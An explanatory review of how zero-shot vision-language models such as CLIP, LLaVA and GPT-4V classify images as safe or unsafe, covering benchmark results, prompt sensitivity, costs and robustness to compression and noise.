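# Zero-shot vision-language models as image moderators: accuracy, robustness to perturbed images, and the effect of fine-tuning

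## What is a zero-shot image classifier, and how is one used to moderate images?

Image moderation means deciding which images a service will show. Social platforms moderate what their users upload, and developers of text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion moderate what their models produce. Both human moderators and classifiers, which are programs that take an image and return a label, do this work. Building a classifier used to require a large set of labelled pictures of whatever it had to detect. A zero-shot image classifier is instead a general model trained on images and text together, and its operator describes the classes in words rather than supplying labelled examples.

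Vision-language models (VLMs) are trained on images and text together. Contrastive VLMs score how well an image matches a piece of text, while generative VLMs take an image and an instruction and write a reply. "Zero-shot" means only that the model is given no examples of the task. If a model was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, its training data almost certainly included violent and sexual images, which is much of the reason the method works.

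### The decision

Moderating an image means labelling it safe or unsafe under a written policy, and sometimes naming the policy category it violates. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of about 10,000 images, takes its policy from the content rules that OpenAI published in 2022 for its image generator DALL·E. The policy has eleven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, political content, public and personal health, and spam.

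A photograph of a campaign rally counts as unsafe under the political category, as does a picture of a vaccination under the health category. This makes some sense for a company worried about fabricated election images, but very little for a news site. Whether an image is unsafe therefore depends on the policy, and a classifier that learned one policy can be wrong under another even when it correctly identifies what an image shows.

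People also disagree about how to label images under a fixed policy. For *UnsafeBench*, two of the researchers labelled each image, and a third reviewed those they disagreed on. The published paper reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.697 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), which counts as substantial agreement. The preprint, by Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), reported 0.47 for the same number of images, which counts as moderate. With either figure, some of a classifier's "errors" will be on images that careful people would also disagree about.

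### Contrastive models: matching an image to a label

The standard contrastive model is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (Radford, Kim et al., 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and text into vectors (lists of numbers) in a shared space. Training used batches of 32,768 pairs and raised the similarity between each image and its own caption while lowering the similarity between that image and the other captions in the batch.

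The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$. To classify, one writes a short text for each class, encodes the texts, and compares each with the encoded image. A softmax then turns the similarities into probabilities that sum to 1. In the notation of Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, the probability of class $i$ out of $K$ is

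$$p(y_i \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\tau \cos(z_v, z_{t,i})\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\big(\tau \cos(z_v, z_{t,j})\big)}$$

where $z_v$ is the image vector, $z_{t,i}$ is the vector of the $i$-th text, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability.

For example, a classifier might compare a photograph of a street fight with two labels, "This image is about something safe" and "This image is about something unsafe". If the cosine similarities are 0.21 and 0.23 (invented numbers) and $\tau = 100$, the exponents are 21 and 23, and the probability of "unsafe" is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88.

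The temperature changes the probabilities but not which label ranks first, since that is always the one with the larger cosine. Radford and colleagues let CLIP learn the temperature during training, starting from a value equivalent to 0.07 as a divisor (about 14 as a multiplier) and capping the multiplier at 100. At a multiplier of 14, the same photograph gets a probability of 0.57, so a service that blocks only above 0.8 would let it through, though it would block it at a multiplier of 100.

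With only two labels the formula collapses to something simpler:

$$p(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\tau\,[\cos(z_v, z_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(z_v, z_{\text{safe}})]\big)}$$

The classification depends only on the difference between the two cosine similarities, so the wording of the "safe" label matters as much as the wording of the "unsafe" one. This is also why Radford and colleagues describe zero-shot CLIP as an ordinary linear classifier. The text encoder generates the classifier's weights from a description, whereas training would normally find them from examples.

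The wording of the label text affects accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, replacing the bare class name with "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the text vectors of 80 different templates added another 3.5. Part of the problem is that class names can be ambiguous. ImageNet's "crane", for example, can mean the machine or the bird. "Unsafe" is presumably a harder label than "crane". Radford and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP weak on several specialised or abstract tasks, such as counting objects or spotting tumours in tissue. On most of their datasets, it scored 10 to 25 points below a linear classifier trained on the same image features with a full set of labelled examples.

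Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, tried the method on morally objectionable images. They put four pairs of opposites into the template "This image is about something <label>.": bad and good behavior, blameworthy and praiseworthy, negative and positive, immoral and moral. "Positive" and "negative" worked best. Without any training on the task, CLIP did about as well as an older network that was pretrained on ImageNet and whose final layer they had trained on the task. CLIP handled one class noticeably better than the other, which they attributed to the handwritten prompts.

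### Generative models: asking for a written answer

A generative VLM attaches an image encoder to a large language model. The usual example is LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, because its design is simple. CLIP's image encoder turns the image into a grid of visual features $Z_v$. A projection $W$ maps these into vectors $H_v$ of the same width as the language model's word embeddings, so the language model can process them like words. The text instruction follows, and the language model generates its reply one token (roughly, one word fragment) at a time.

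LLaVA 1.5, the version in UnsafeBench, combines a CLIP encoder for images 336 pixels wide, a two-layer projection network, and the language model Vicuna 1.5, according to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024). The survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes two stages of training. The first adjusts only the projection, using images with captions. The second also adjusts weights in the language model, using a large set of instructions and answers, many of them written by GPT-4. The CLIP encoder stays frozen.

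To moderate images with such a model, one puts the policy in the prompt. Qu and colleagues wrote three prompts. The first asks the model to classify the image as safe or unsafe, so the model relies on the meaning of "unsafe" it learned in training. The second adds the definition of the category. The third also tells the model to forget its own definition and follow the new one. They tested all three prompts on two open models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, and on GPT-4V, OpenAI's version of GPT-4 that can read images. Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4V.

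To turn the written replies into labels, the researchers trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to sort each one as safe, unsafe or uncertain. It classified 99.2% of 600 sampled replies correctly. About 0.1% of its predictions were uncertain, typically because the vision-language model had described the picture without judging it, and these got a random label. The final label for each image was the majority vote over the three prompts. The researchers counted refusals to answer as "unsafe", reasoning that the image had triggered the model's own safeguards. This is sensible, but it means that a model that refuses often will score better on unsafe images and worse on harmless ones.

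In this literature, a "VLM classifier" consists of a model, prompts, a reply parser and a voting rule, and changing any of them can change the score. Unlike a contrastive model's output, a written "unsafe" comes with no probability, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms cannot just raise a threshold unless the model also provides the probabilities of its output tokens.

### The conventional classifiers

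Smaller classifiers built to detect particular kinds of unsafe image came first, and they remain the obvious baseline for comparison. Qu and colleagues tested five that researchers and developers use.

| Classifier | Looks for | Backbone | Fitted by | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | Morally negative images | CLIP | Prompt learning | SMID, a database of 2,941 real images with moral ratings |
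| NudeNet | Nudity | Xception | Full supervised training | About 160,000 automatically labelled real images |
| LAION NSFW detector | Sexual content and nudity | CLIP | Small network on top | Part of LAION-400M (real images) |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 20 concepts such as "nude" and "sex" | CLIP | Preset distance thresholds | None reported |
| MultiHeaded | Sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images | CLIP | Five linear heads | 800 AI-generated images |

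Four of the five classifiers use CLIP as their backbone, the part that turns pixels into features, and so does LLaVA. The distinction between "conventional" and "vision-language" classifiers is therefore blurred, because both often use a CLIP encoder and differ in what they do with its features. The Stable Diffusion filter is itself very nearly a zero-shot classifier. It compares the image vector with the text vectors of its 20 concepts and blocks the image if any comparison crosses a threshold.

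The five classifiers differ greatly in what they cover. NudeNet does not detect hate symbols, and Q16, the broadest of the five, does not cover sexual content. Researchers often run both and treat an image as unsafe if either flags it.

### Ways to adapt a model

If zero-shot classification is not good enough, labelled examples can improve it. The main methods for doing this differ in how much of the model they change.

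Linear probing keeps the encoder frozen and trains a single linear layer to map the encoder's vector for each training image to class scores. For a vector of 768 numbers and two classes, that layer has 1,538 trainable values. Qu and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a small network with layers of 768, 384 and 2 units. They train eleven of these networks, one per category.

Prompt learning also leaves the model frozen but replaces the handwritten prompt with a trained one. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) presents a method called CoOp, which gives the text encoder $[V]_1[V]_2\dots[V]_M[\text{CLASS}]$. The class name stays a real word, while training adjusts the $M$ vectors before it, which need not correspond to real words.

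To build Q16, Schramowski and colleagues start from the vectors of two handwritten sentences and train those vectors directly, without using the text encoder again. The result is a linear classifier of the same form as zero-shot CLIP, with a better starting point than random weights, and it needs very little data. Accuracy passed 90% with 60 training images and, for the best CLIP model, reached 96.3% with all 1,506. However, the test was made easier by keeping only images whose average moral rating fell below 2.5 or above 3.5. This removed the 1,267 borderline images out of 2,941, which are the ones a moderator most needs help with.

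*Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that CoOp's learned prompts overfit the classes in the training data and transferred poorly to other classes of the same dataset. This is a drawback for moderation because policies change and add categories.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, reaches inside the model. A neural network consists largely of weight matrices. LoRA keeps each original matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds a trainable correction:

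$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $n_{\text{out}}$ rows and $n_{\text{in}}$ columns, then $B$ is $n_{\text{out}} \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n_{\text{in}}$, with the rank $r$ much smaller than either dimension. The correction then has $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ trainable values instead of $n_{\text{in}} n_{\text{out}}$ (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). For a square matrix 4,096 wide and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 values instead of 16.8 million. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA with a rank of 128, which gives about a million values for a matrix of that size, a sixteenth of the original number. The training replies all gave a safety status and then the violated category, and this fixed format also makes the output far easier to parse.

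Full fine-tuning updates every weight. It is the most flexible method and the most expensive, because each task then needs its own complete copy of the model. *LoRA* (2021) reports 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a third of the memory, and equal or better quality on the language models it tested. (The training images can also be ones altered to defeat the model, which makes the method adversarial fine-tuning.)

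A better starting model can improve results more than additional training does. On the moral-rating images, Schramowski and colleagues compared versions of one network design, ResNet50. The version pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection reached 82.1% with a linear probe and 85.0% with full fine-tuning. The CLIP version reached 90.6% with its weights frozen and only the prompts trained. Its 5.6-point lead over the fully fine-tuned version is about twice the 2.9 points that full fine-tuning added, though the comparison is rough because the two versions differ in more than their pretraining data.

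### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 images, of which 100 are unsafe (again, invented numbers).

| | Classifier answers "unsafe" | Classifier answers "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Image is unsafe | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) |
| Image is safe | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) |

- **Precision** is the share of flagged images that really are unsafe: 80 / 170 = 0.47.
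- **Recall** is the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags: 80 / 100 = 0.80.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.59.
- **False positive rate** is the share of safe images that the classifier flags by mistake: 90 / 900 = 0.10.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the accuracy on unsafe images and the accuracy on safe ones: (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85.

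Plain accuracy is 890 / 1,000, or 0.89. A program that answered "safe" for every image would have a plain accuracy of 0.90, but a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a recall of zero. This is why hardly anyone relies on plain accuracy when unsafe images are rare.

F1 also depends on how common unsafe images are. If the classifier's recall and false positive rate stay the same, its F1 rises to 0.84 on a set of 500 unsafe and 500 safe images. It drops to about 0.14 when only one image in a hundred is unsafe, because false alarms then far outnumber correct flags. About 40% of the images in UnsafeBench are unsafe, so an F1 score from that benchmark is fine for ranking classifiers on the same images, but it is a poor forecast of how many flags would be correct on a live platform.

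A single score also doesn't show which kind of error a classifier tends to make. In the hate category of UnsafeBench, Q16 missed 30.6% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe ones, while GPT-4V missed only 14.4% but wrongly flagged 42.5%. Q16 has the better F1, 0.533 against 0.423, but Qu and colleagues point out that misses may matter more to a platform, which would favor GPT-4V. With 160 hateful images among 990, however, those rates imply that roughly seven in ten of GPT-4V's flags were false alarms. That might be acceptable to a service that sends flagged images to human reviewers, but probably not to one that deletes them automatically.

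## How accurately do vision-language models spot unsafe images without training for the task?

In UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues found that GPT-4V was the best zero-shot model, with an F1 score of 0.709. The two open models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, scored 0.559 and 0.549. Both scores are slightly below what a program would get by flagging every image. About 40% of the images are unsafe, so that program would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.40, and an F1 of 0.57.

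That kind of program gets a relatively high F1 score even though it would be useless to a platform, so the open models may still be detecting some real difference between safe and unsafe images. But 0.55 is a weak result on this set. All three models date from 2023. Newer ones do well on some tests and surprisingly badly on others.

### The images and their labels

To find unsafe images, Qu and colleagues turned the definitions in the DALL·E policy into keywords and had a language model, Vicuna-33b, suggest ten more specific examples per category, such as "Swastika" for hate. They used the resulting 158 keywords to search LAION-5B, which holds 5.85 billion captioned images from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of more than 5 million AI-generated images, most of them made with Stable Diffusion. The searches returned 12,932 images, 5,815 from LAION-5B and 7,117 from Lexica.

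Annotators labeled images as safe, unsafe or not applicable. They used "not applicable" for blurry pictures and illegible text. The researchers dropped the 2,786 not-applicable images, which left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe ones.

The safe images came from the same searches as the unsafe ones, so a "safe" image in the hate category is one that turned up in a search for hate symbols. This gave the researchers the borderline cases they wanted, but it also makes false alarms much more likely than they would be on ordinary uploads.

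The labels also limit how high any model can score. The published paper gives a raw agreement of 78.0% between annotators. The preprint gives only the lower Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, which works out to about 66% agreement given how common each label is. For a rough idea of what this means, suppose that every annotator mislabels a share $e$ of the images, independently of the others and equally often in both directions. Two annotators then agree with probability

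$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

and the majority label of three annotators is wrong with probability $3e^2 - 2e^3$. The rest follows from the share of unsafe images.

| | If annotators agree on 78% | If annotators agree on 66% |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of one annotator | 13% | 21% |
| Wrong labels after the majority vote | 4% | 12% |
| Best possible F1 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| F1 of one more equally careful person | 0.81 | 0.66 |

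GPT-4V therefore scores about ten points below a careful human if the published figure is right, but already above one if the preprint's figure is right. The assumptions behind this comparison are crude, because people tend to make mistakes on the same hard images and some of the disagreements were over images the researchers later removed. Still, a classifier that Qu and colleagues trained on part of the dataset scored 0.859 on the rest, slightly above the human score implied by the preprint's figure, which fits the published figure better.

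### Scores by category

The overall scores hide a wide spread. The table adds Q16 for comparison.

| Category | GPT-4V | InstructBLIP | LLaVA | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.847 | 0.777 | 0.780 | not covered |
| Shocking | 0.839 | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.784 |
| Illegal activity | 0.780 | 0.687 | 0.519 | 0.571 |
| Political | 0.780 | 0.660 | 0.266 | 0.482 |
| Violence | 0.738 | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.648 |
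| Harassment | 0.681 | 0.368 | 0.189 | 0.475 |
| Deception | 0.673 | 0.506 | 0.332 | 0.652 |
| Self-harm | 0.590 | 0.333 | 0.590 | 0.483 |
| Spam | 0.537 | 0.490 | 0.054 | not covered |
| Health | 0.492 | 0.545 | 0.575 | 0.498 |
| Hate | 0.423 | 0.270 | 0.210 | 0.533 |

GPT-4V ranks first or ties for first in every category except health and hate, but its lead over the tools researchers already use is modest. Two of those tools, Q16 and NudeNet, together score 0.665 on the categories they cover.

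All three vision-language models are weakest on hateful images. Flagging every image in that category would give an F1 of 0.28, and neither open model beats that. GPT-4V's main problem is its false positive rate of 0.425, which makes sense if the safe images came from searches for hate symbols and resemble hateful ones. It also misses some obvious cases. Among the images that both GPT-4V and Q16 missed, Qu and colleagues found tattooed swastikas and the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature that circulates as a meme. They count 58 hateful images that both classifiers missed, which is hard to reconcile with their own rates, since missing 14.4% of 160 hateful images comes to only 23. Perhaps the count includes images from other categories.

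GPT-4V's overall F1 is about the same on web images (0.712) and AI-generated ones (0.707), but only because large differences between categories cancel out. Its score on political content rises from 0.605 on web images to 0.909 on generated ones, while its score falls from 0.827 to 0.422 on deception (here, conspiracy theories and major geopolitical events) and from 0.718 to 0.171 on spam. LLaVA's overall F1 rises from 0.426 on web images to 0.634 on generated ones. Some of that increase arises because more of the generated images are unsafe (44% against 36%), which alone would raise the F1 of a program that flags everything from 0.53 to 0.61.

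### Recognising a concept and judging it unsafe

A model may classify a swastika as safe because it doesn't recognise the symbol, or because it recognises the symbol but doesn't treat it as a violation. An F1 score doesn't distinguish these errors. *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts* (Qu, Backes and Zhang, 2025) tested recognition and judgement separately. The study collected about 1,500 images of 75 unsafe concepts, such as assaults and sexual harassment, and asked eight vision-language models both what the images showed and whether it was acceptable. Most of the models recognised the concepts accurately but sometimes classified them as safe. The open models also showed a consistent gap between their results on concepts in pictures and on the same concepts in text.

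If the model already identifies what an image shows, a better image encoder won't improve the classifier much, but a clearer statement of the rule might.

In UnsafeBench, GPT-4V's score also depended on how the prompt defined "unsafe". When asked only to classify an image as safe or unsafe, the model scored 0.61. Adding the definition of the category raised this to 0.68, and telling the model to forget its own definition of "unsafe" raised it to 0.71. The images were the same each time, so the ten-point gain came from applying a different standard. The test was also easier than real moderation, because the definition supplied was for the one category under test, and a platform doesn't know in advance which of its rules an upload might break.

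*Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) finds a similar pattern in newer models. It compares eight models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on violations in food safety, construction safety, advertising and platform content. Google's Gemini models had the highest recall in all four areas. The others were competitive on construction safety but found a substantially smaller share of the violations in platform content. A plausible reason is that a model can spot a missing hard hat mainly by looking, but has to know what a content policy forbids to recognize a violation of it.

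### How much the wording matters

GPT-4V scored 0.709 with a majority vote over three prompts, practically the same as with its best prompt alone. Voting tripled the number of queries, but it protected against choosing the worst prompt, which is useful when nobody knows beforehand which prompt that is.

Weng, Li and Martin (2026) ran a much larger test of wording in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*. They ran seven newer open models on the 2,037 test images of UnsafeBench, with 15 versions of the same request. In every version, they told the model to begin its reply with U for unsafe or S for safe. They then used the probabilities the model gave to those two letters to calculate a score between 0 and 1.

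They used AUROC to measure how well the scores rank images. AUROC is the probability that a random unsafe image gets a higher score than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Worst wording | Median wording | Best wording | Average of all 15 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.351 | 0.792 | 0.805 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.430 | 0.774 | 0.800 | 0.766 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.467 | 0.781 | 0.794 | 0.790 |
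| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.493 | 0.766 | 0.789 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.486 | 0.754 | 0.784 | 0.762 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 0.494 | 0.698 | 0.784 | 0.761 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.515 | 0.652 | 0.712 | 0.708 |

With its worst wording, Gemma-3 ranked the images in roughly the reverse of the correct order. A person would treat the different wordings as the same request, and 87% of the variation in scores arose between prompts that asked for the same output format. The models were also wrong more often on images whose scores varied more, with error rates of 44% to 50% for the tenth of images that varied most and 16% to 33% for the tenth that varied least.

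The scores are also far too confident. Across the seven models and two benchmarks, a typical prompt's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points. In every case, the typical prompt did worse than a constant answer of "50% unsafe" on negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident mistakes. Averaging the scores from all 15 prompt wordings corrected much of this without any labelled data, and averaging three gave about 60% of the benefit.

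On average, the models still miss most unsafe images when they are allowed to wrongly flag only a few safe ones. Weng and colleagues chose thresholds that would wrongly flag 5% of safe training images. On the test images, the best prompt at this setting caught 30.7% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 5.9% of the safe ones, averaged over the seven models. A threshold set on one kind of image may not hold on another. When they applied the same thresholds to HoliSafe-Bench, which pairs images with questions, the share of safe inputs wrongly flagged rose to between 16% and 17%.

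These results probably understate what the models can do, because none of the 15 wordings included a policy. A model given no reason to classify a campaign poster as unsafe will call it safe, and UnsafeBench counts that as an error.

### From reply to label: the privacy study

When an operator has only a model's written reply, the rule for interpreting it can matter as much as the model. The clearest example comes from a related task, classifying photographs as private or fit to share. *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (Baia, Xompero and Cavallaro, 2025) tested LLaVA, Phi-3.5-Vision and MiniCPM on two standard datasets, PrivacyAlert (1,796 test images, a quarter of them private) and IPD (6,912 images, a third private).

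The researchers' short prompt asked whether the image was likely to contain private information and requested a yes or no in square brackets. LLaVA answered in that format, but MiniCPM often wrote several sentences instead, and the researchers could not extract a decision from 87.97% of its replies on PrivacyAlert. A longer prompt, adapted from the human annotators' instructions, reduced that share to 21.38%.

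An evaluation needs a rule for counting the undecided images. Under the short prompt, MiniCPM's recall on private images was 82.4% when undecided images were counted as private and 5.1% when they were counted as public, based on the same replies. Qu and colleagues similarly counted refusals as "unsafe", though that rule affects the results only to the extent that the models refuse.

Part of MiniCPM's problem may be the rule Baia and colleagues used to read its replies, which recognised only answers in square brackets. In one reply they print, the model begins with "No" and explains that the image probably isn't private. UnsafeBench's trained classifier, which sorts replies by meaning, would presumably have handled that reply.

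None of this affects LLaVA's results, which are the fairest test of the zero-shot approach here. Baia and colleagues compared LLaVA with S2P, a privacy classifier of about 24 million parameters that two of them, Xompero and Cavallaro, had built earlier.

| | LLaVA, short prompt | S2P |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, PrivacyAlert | 73.4% | 75.4% |
| Balanced accuracy, IPD | 71.3% | 80.5% |
| Recall on private images, PrivacyAlert | 89.3% | 63.1% |
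| Precision on private images, PrivacyAlert | 41.2% | 63.1% |
| Parameters | 13 billion | about 24 million |
| Time per image | about 0.5 seconds | 8.75 milliseconds |

LLaVA and S2P have similar balanced accuracy on PrivacyAlert but make opposite mistakes. LLaVA finds most of the private photographs, but nearly six in ten of the images it flags are not private. A service that warns users before they post might still prefer LLaVA, since a needless warning does little harm. That argument doesn't apply on IPD, where S2P leads by nine points and also finds slightly more of the private images.

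The longer prompt helped MiniCPM but hurt LLaVA. On IPD, LLaVA's recall on private images fell from 70.5% to 10.2%, so it called nearly everything public. More instruction also helped GPT-4V in UnsafeBench, so the effect evidently depends on the model.

S2P is nearly 60 times faster than LLaVA, and the gap would be larger on the same hardware. LLaVA ran on an H100, a top data-centre chip, while S2P ran on a GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card from 2016. Phi-3.5-Vision and MiniCPM took about 2 and 4.6 seconds per image on a card between the two in power.

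### Newer models

The models' age alone doesn't explain the low scores on UnsafeBench. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.233 on its test images for Qwen3-Omni, a recent general model that handles text, images, audio and video, against 0.35 to 0.85 for guard models. Unless its flags were less accurate than random ones, Qwen3-Omni caught at most about 17% of the unsafe images. Related models in the Qwen3-VL series rank the same images by safety tolerably well with most prompt wordings, so Qwen3-Omni's low score may reflect a bias against answering "unsafe" more than an inability to recognize unsafe images.

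Results on other image sets vary just as much:

- OpenAI's GPT-4o classified about 83% and 76% of images correctly on two sets by Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVision*, 8.6 and 15.5 points behind the guard model that they had built.
- Claude Opus 4.6 did best among the leading general models in *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026), which tested them on 354 memes, many of them about COVID-19. Its accuracy was 78.8%, so it misjudged about one meme in five.
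- Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with no safety training beyond its general training, scored 48.7 out of 100 in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), where the policy changes between tests. The guard model LlavaGuard-7B scored 44.2. Depending on the policy, Qwen's score ranged from 20.6 to 70.9.

ModerationBench, from *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* by Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing to a field test. It consists of 4,000 real posts from the social network Bluesky, with their text and images, which the researchers labelled under Bluesky's own policy. Agreement between the researchers was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.813, on a similar scale to Fleiss' kappa). The models were given the full policy, about 3,000 words, but no examples.

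One thousand of the posts are a random sample of everything on the network, and only 2.7% of those are unsafe.

| Random posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (open) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 (open) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

An F1 of 0.60 is much more impressive here than on UnsafeBench, because flagging everything would score only 0.05. Gemini 3.5 found about 18 of the 27 unsafe posts and raised about 15 false alarms in a thousand posts. With so few unsafe posts, finding one more or one fewer changes recall by almost four points, so the order of the models is less certain than it looks in the table. The models' advantage over Bluesky's existing system, which found about three of the 27, is more certain.

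All four models scored 0.92 on another thousand posts, which Bluesky had already moderated. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the researchers judged 83.7% of those posts unsafe and flagging every one would score 0.91. A third, more informative set contains posts that resemble moderated ones but that Bluesky had left alone. About 35% of them are unsafe, and the models scored between 0.77 and 0.83, against 0.51 for flagging everything. None of the models flagged any of the 1,000 posts from verified organisations that served as a check on false alarms.

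Majumdar and colleagues also varied how much of the policy they gave the models. With only the names and short descriptions of the labels, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Detailed rules, including the exceptions, roughly halved the number of posts flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. But the models seem to use the policy selectively. When asked to cite the rules behind its decisions on the already moderated posts, Gemma 4 never cited about half of the 177 rules. Disagreements between Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 were often about rudeness, with Gemma citing the definition of "rude" and Qwen citing the exceptions to it.

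### What it costs

Qu and colleagues spent about 50 minutes and $20 classifying 1,000 images with GPT-4V, which they considered impractical for large collections. In ModerationBench, a run with the full policy cost up to $49 with Gemini 3.5 and $63 with GPT-5.6, or roughly $12 and $16 per 1,000 posts. These prices are not much lower than GPT-4V's, but each ModerationBench query included a 3,000-word policy as well as the post.

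Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, processed about 49 posts with images per minute when given the full policy and 61 when given only the labels. Its operator pays for hardware instead of queries. When shown earlier moderation decisions instead of the written policy, Gemini achieved almost the same F1 (0.59) at about three times the cost.

Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts between March and December 2025, about 3.7 million a day. At those rates, checking every post with Gemini 3.5 would cost about $45,000 a day, and using Gemma 4 would require about 50 copies of their setup running around the clock. Both figures are overestimates, since many posts have no image and take less time to check. Bluesky is also small for a social network.

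## What happens when images are compressed, blurred, resized or restyled?

The models in these tests received images largely as the researchers had collected them. Images on a real service are often lower quality, because phones and websites compress them, users post screenshots of screenshots, and the moderation system usually resizes an image before the model processes it. Researchers call this damage "corruption" rather than an attack because nobody designed it to fool the classifier.

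How much accuracy drops depends more on the kind of damage than on how bad the image looks to a person. JPEG compression reduced accuracy very little in both studies described here that measured it. Resizing and warping can reduce it a great deal, although the evidence for this comes from general question answering.

### Compression, lighting and noise

In the privacy study, the test closest to moderation, Baia and colleagues damaged the PrivacyAlert test photographs in four ways and ran LLaVA, Phi-3.5-Vision and the small privacy classifier S2P on them. They left out MiniCPM because it had done worse than the other two vision-language models.

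- **JPEG compression** ran from quality 100 down to 25.
- **Gamma correction** brightens or darkens an image by raising each pixel value to a power, here between 0.1 and 10. At those extremes a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.93 (nearly white) or 0.001 (black).
- **Salt noise** adds bright specks. The researchers generated random values and kept only those above a threshold, which they lowered from 255 (no noise) to 150. If the random values were uniform, the lowest threshold affected about 41% of pixels.
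- **Gaussian noise** adds a random amount, centred on zero, to every pixel. Its standard deviation went up to 0.40, which is enormous if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| | LLaVA | Phi-3.5-Vision | S2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| Gamma correction | Steady | Steady, but more undecided replies | Worse on much darker images |
| Salt noise | Worse, with more images called private | More sensitive than LLaVA | Worse when heavy |
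| Gaussian noise | Steady | More sensitive than LLaVA | Worse when heavy |

LLaVA was the most robust overall. On clean images, its balanced accuracy was only two points below S2P's, so it presumably overtakes S2P under heavy enough Gaussian noise. Baia and colleagues suggest that training S2P on damaged images could make it more robust.

### Which way the errors go

Baia and colleagues also checked which of LLaVA's correct answers on clean images changed when the images were perturbed. Most changes were from public to private. Photographs that LLaVA had correctly called private mostly stayed private, even when heavily damaged.

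This shift toward answering "private" is safer for a service that warns people before they post something sensitive, but it produces more false alarms, and LLaVA already raised too many. Its precision and recall on clean images imply that it labeled about 54% of the photographs private, when only 25% were. Some of its stability probably comes from this bias, since a program that always answered "private" would never miss a private photograph because of noise.

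It is also unclear whether a moderation prompt would produce errors in the same direction. In LLaVA's prompt, "yes" meant private. If damage makes the model more likely to answer "yes" whatever the question, then asking "Is this image safe?" would let more unsafe images through. Baia and colleagues used only one prompt for these tests, so their results don't show whether this happens. An operator could check by asking both "Is this image safe?" and "Is this image unsafe?" about the same damaged images.

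### When an undecided answer counts as correct

Phi-3.5-Vision gave no clear decision on 127 of the clean photographs, or 7.07%. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, that number rose to 601, or 33.46%. Every kind of damage except JPEG compression increased it.

Baia and colleagues counted every undecided reply as "private". This rule errs on the side of protecting users, but it makes the model look more robust than it is. If Phi-3.5-Vision correctly labels a clean photograph private but gives an undecided reply once noise is added, the reply still counts as correct. If it wrongly labels a clean private photograph public, an undecided reply to the noisy version counts as an improvement. An undecided reply counts as an error only when the photograph is public.

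In one published example, Phi-3.5-Vision's replies about a private photograph changed as salt noise was added. At first they leaned toward "public" without a clear yes or no, and later they said the model could not determine the answer. Both replies counted as correct under the scoring rule.

The published recall figures imply that 77 of the 127 undecided replies on clean images were about private photographs. A rough estimate of how large the effect could be assumes that the 474 extra undecided replies under noise fell at random on images the model had previously classified, and that its other answers stayed the same.

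| Undecided replies count as | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, noisy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Private" | 66.8% | 62.0% | 4.8 points |
| Errors | 58.2% | 41.7% | 16.5 points |

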